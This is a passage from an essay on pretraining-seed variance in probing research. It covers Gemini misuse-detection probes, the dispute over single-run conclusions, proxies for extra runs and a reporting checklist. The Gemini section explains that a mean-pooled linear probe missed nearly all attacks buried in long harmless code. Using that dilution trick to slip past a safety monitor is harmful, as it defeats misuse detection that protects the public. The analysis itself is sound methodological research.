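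| Removing random heads raises Pythia 1B's induction accuracy ninefold (Xu) | Control heads | Average of 8% over eight new draws, against 36% | Failed |
| Larger language models are more biased (Baldini and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Size explains little of the variation | Weakened, but not by pretraining seeds |
| BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline (Müller-Eberstein and colleagues) | Pretraining | Average depths stable over five runs | Coarse order held, finer order open |

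## What can be concluded from a single pretrained model?

A single pretrained model can support firm conclusions about that model. It can also show that a training recipe can produce a certain property, but not how often the recipe does so.

### Monitoring one deployed model

Google uses probes to detect Gemini users who ask for help with cyberattacks. These probes only have to work on the weights Google has deployed, so their performance on a Gemini retrained from another seed is irrelevant. Their measured error still depends on the probe seed and the choice of test prompts.

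In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind fitted each probe design with 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest validation loss, and tested that probe on other prompts. The loss is a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Choosing the best seed instead of the one with the median validation loss lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, though the median reduction was only 0.003.

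The choice of probe design mattered much more than the choice of seed. With the median seed for each, the best design had a test loss of 0.025 and a simple linear probe had 0.064. That gap is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. The linear probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a large amount of harmless code barely changes the result. It missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The design the researchers selected for further experiments averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, and it missed 3%.

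They still recommend fitting several seeds, because a single fit can be unlucky. To compare designs, they repeatedly resampled the 100 fits of each design and picked the best fit. The selected design beat the linear probes in every resample. It beat a design from AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for writing and improving programs, only 51% of the time.

This bootstrap resamples the probe seeds but not the prompts, and some groups of prompts are small. The selected probe wrongly flagged 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which matches 7 out of 61, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

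Other choices in fitting a probe can change a conclusion about one model. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared a pretrained image model, DINOv3-B/16, with untrained copies of it, using linear probes to read the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With the same fixed penalty on large probe weights for both networks, the probes explained 88% of the variation in position for the pretrained model and 33% for the untrained one. Tuning the penalty for each network raised these figures to 91% and 66%, which reduced the apparent benefit of pretraining from 55 percentage points to 25 without any change to the model.

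### Claims that go beyond one model

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This probe detects attacks on this deployed model | One model, several probe fits, many test prompts |
| Models trained this way can encode part of speech | One model that does |
| Training method A makes syntax easier to read out than method B | Several runs of each method |
| Architecture A stores syntax in earlier layers than architecture B | Several runs of each architecture |
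| Models learn part of speech before names | Several runs with early checkpoints |
| Larger models encode names better | Several runs at each size |

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) gives an example of evidence that can support a claim about a training method. The researchers studied how the training objective affects the match between a GPT-style model's activations and human brain activity. They trained ten models for each of three objectives, changing only the initial weights between runs. For each objective, they compared how far apart the models place the same inputs, across all 45 pairs of runs. These distances don't depend on a network's coordinates, so the comparison needs no alignment. To compare objectives, they used permutation tests on runs matched by seed.

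Kutluozen and colleagues report a trend with model size from single runs. They reversed the usual probe by predicting the image model's activations from the positions of the objects. The positions explained 26% of the variance for the small DINOv3 model, 19% for the base model and 17% for the large one. The 95% intervals for each model's lead over its untrained copy didn't overlap across the three sizes.

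But the intervals come from resampling scenes, so they show only that these three checkpoints differ. If size had no effect, three runs would still fall in this order one time in six. Kutluozen and colleagues rightly limit their conclusions to the models they tested.

### The dispute over seeds

Researchers disagree about how many results change with the pretraining seed, and about whether finding out is worth the compute.

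Evidence for relying on one run comes from *PolyPythias*, in which Van der Wal and colleagues found similar average probe scores and learning curves across ten seeds. They also suggest that trends in smaller models reliably predict those in larger ones. If so, a researcher loses little by studying one normal run. Extra runs also take a lot of compute. The ten Llama-2 runs by Madaan and colleagues processed 2.1 trillion tokens in total. The same compute could have trained one model on ten times as much text as each run used, and that model would be more useful for many questions.

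Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, take the other side, arguing that a science of AI has to study how training produces a model's behaviour, and that this requires comparing runs. Most research on internal mechanisms examines one model, often at one checkpoint, so a researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually doesn't know whether a model trained from another seed would have it. The paper cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that general mechanisms stay the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons that take part change considerably. A claim that a particular neuron detects indirect objects would then describe a detail of one model.

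They use data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, to show how easily researchers confuse the two kinds of question. Researchers can ask which examples would matter if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, or which examples mattered in the run that took place. The answers can differ because text that appears late in training has more influence on the model. The second question is about a single model, so averaging over reshuffled runs doesn't answer it.

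The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Stella Biderman and Naomi Saphra are coauthors of both papers, and van der Wal and colleagues themselves warn that conclusions from single runs may be misleading. The stability results mostly concern averages and timing, while the position paper focuses more on which components perform a function. Both can be right, since average scores vary much less between seeds than probe directions and head positions do. A researcher who reports average part-of-speech accuracy therefore needs extra seeds less than one who makes a claim about a specific layer or head.

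Each side also has a gap in its evidence. The stability results only cover models with up to 410 million parameters. The position paper reviews other researchers' experiments, and some of these varied something other than the pretraining seed. For example, it cites the finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model from different initial weights can learn different features.

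Biderman and colleagues also respond to the view that safety work can't wait for a theory of training. They accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but think that relying on them causes many recurring safety failures. A probe that monitors Gemini is such a fix, and whether it works today doesn't depend on other pretraining seeds.

### When no other seeds exist

Most developers release one model per recipe. Trott considers the objection that this makes it too hard to study whether findings generalise. He adds that the problem is even worse, because research and commercial interests determine which models exist, so the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones. But a question can matter even if it is hard to investigate. Researchers can already use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and they don't need every kind of data for every question. For instance,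 they don't need intermediate checkpoints to study whether a head appears in the same layer across seeds.

The reply makes a good case that the question matters, but it offers little help to someone who studies one large commercial model, because she can't learn from Pythia's seeds how stable that model's training recipe is. She can still limit her claim to the model she has, and Trott agrees that generalising isn't a concern for research that only describes individual models.

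He also considers the objection that automated tools could map each new model from scratch, which would reduce the need to generalise. He answers that researchers would still need a theory to describe how models resemble one another. The objection is stronger for probes than for the circuits he discusses, because refitting a probe to a new model already takes little effort.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained and released 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten that vary the initial weights and ten that vary the data order. These models are more than twice the size of the largest PolyPythias models. Without pretraining new models, researchers could use them to test whether probe scores stay stable at this size, although the set doesn't vary initial weights and data order together.

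### What can stand in for more runs?

**Small models with several seeds.** Heineman and colleagues tested how well small models predict the ranking of larger ones. They used models trained on 25 different text collections. For each pair of collections, they checked whether models with 60 to 750 million parameters ranked the two in the same order as models with 1 billion. How often this worked depended on the benchmark, and they could partly predict it from a signal-to-noise ratio:

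$$\text{ratio} \;=\; \frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score})\,/\,\text{mean score, across models}}{\text{standard deviation}\,/\,\text{mean score, across the last checkpoints of a run}}$$

Suppose probe scores range from 0.70 to 0.82 across models, with a mean of 0.76, and the last checkpoints of one run also average 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ratio of the range across models to the standard deviation across checkpoints is then 12. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variation in how often small models gave the right ranking.

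Heineman and colleagues measured benchmark scores, so the result may not hold for probes. If it does, small models can be used to roughly estimate the seed variance and to identify which comparisons are likely to hold at a larger size. They can't replace large runs for studying properties or training failures that appear only at larger scale.

**Other model families.** A result that repeats across separately trained families, as in the 11 models that Cho and colleagues probed, is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. In the drawn scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues found that all six of their image transformers carried more information about object positions than untrained copies did. If pretraining made no difference, all six would beat their untrained copies only one time in 64. However, three of the six are different sizes of DINOv3, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

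Repeating a probing experiment across model families can support a broader claim than repeating it across several seeds of one recipe, because it also covers different designs. But the families differ in both design and seed, so this repetition can't measure seed variance. If a finding fails in one family, the researcher can't tell whether the design or the seed is responsible.

Repeating a study at another model size has the same limitation. *Start Making Sense(s)* repeats all its analyses in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to the smallest model, but only the comparison across seeds revealed that the important heads change layers.

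**Several checkpoints of one run.** Heineman and colleagues also found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between a run's last checkpoints varied more between seeds. The R² was 0.82 for models with different initial weights and 0.86 for models with different data orders. A researcher can therefore use late checkpoints to find out which scores are noisy without training more models.

A high R² between checkpoint spread and seed spread doesn't make the checkpoint spread a valid error bar. If every benchmark varied twice as much between seeds as between checkpoints, the R² would be 1, but an error bar from checkpoints would be half as long as it should be. Checkpoints are an even worse guide to directions and locations. Probe directions change little late in a BERT run, and a head with a particular function in layer 3 will almost certainly stay there, but the directions and the head's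 layer can differ in another seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated only the fine-tuning of their 36-billion-parameter model. The seed changed the order of the data and the initial weights of the small matrices that fine-tuning adds to the model. They kept the test questions the same and always took the model's most likely next token, so any difference in score came from training. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the sampling of test questions.

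Repeating the fine-tuning is a good substitute for repeating the pretraining when the claim is about a fine-tuning method applied to one base model. It can't show how another base model would behave, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. In Yang and Park's small transformers, repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed about three quarters of the variance.

For claims about early learning, another shortcut is to train several seeds briefly. The five short BERT runs by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues together took a tenth of the steps of one full run, yet they covered the period in which probe scores rise fastest. Short runs like these can test whether models learn part of speech before named entities in every seed. They can't show how the finished models differ or whether a run would have failed later.

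### A reporting checklist

1. **Which seeds varied.** State whether the runs differ in initial weights, data order, fine-tuning, probe fitting or the split of the test data. If the study uses one pretrained model, name the checkpoint and word the claim accordingly.

2. **How many runs.** Give the number of pretraining runs for each recipe and size, and separately the number of probes per run. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and the spread across seeds.

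3. **The unit of resampling.** Say whether an interval comes from resampling runs, probe fits, test words or several of these. Intervals that leave out one run at a time, as in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, need a correction for the overlap between samples. With ten runs, the ten leave-one-out averages vary only about a third as much as the average would across new sets of ten runs.

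4. **Results for each seed.** Publish one score per run for each task and layer, as well as the mean. Readers can then see whether one run produces the whole effect, whether two recipes overlap, and whether a claimed order holds in every run. For training curves, give each run's onset.

5. **How outlier runs were handled.** Choose the rule for identifying outliers before looking at the probe scores, and name the runs it excludes. Report the result with and without them. With a single model, check the training loss for spikes, if the developers have published it, and say if they haven't.
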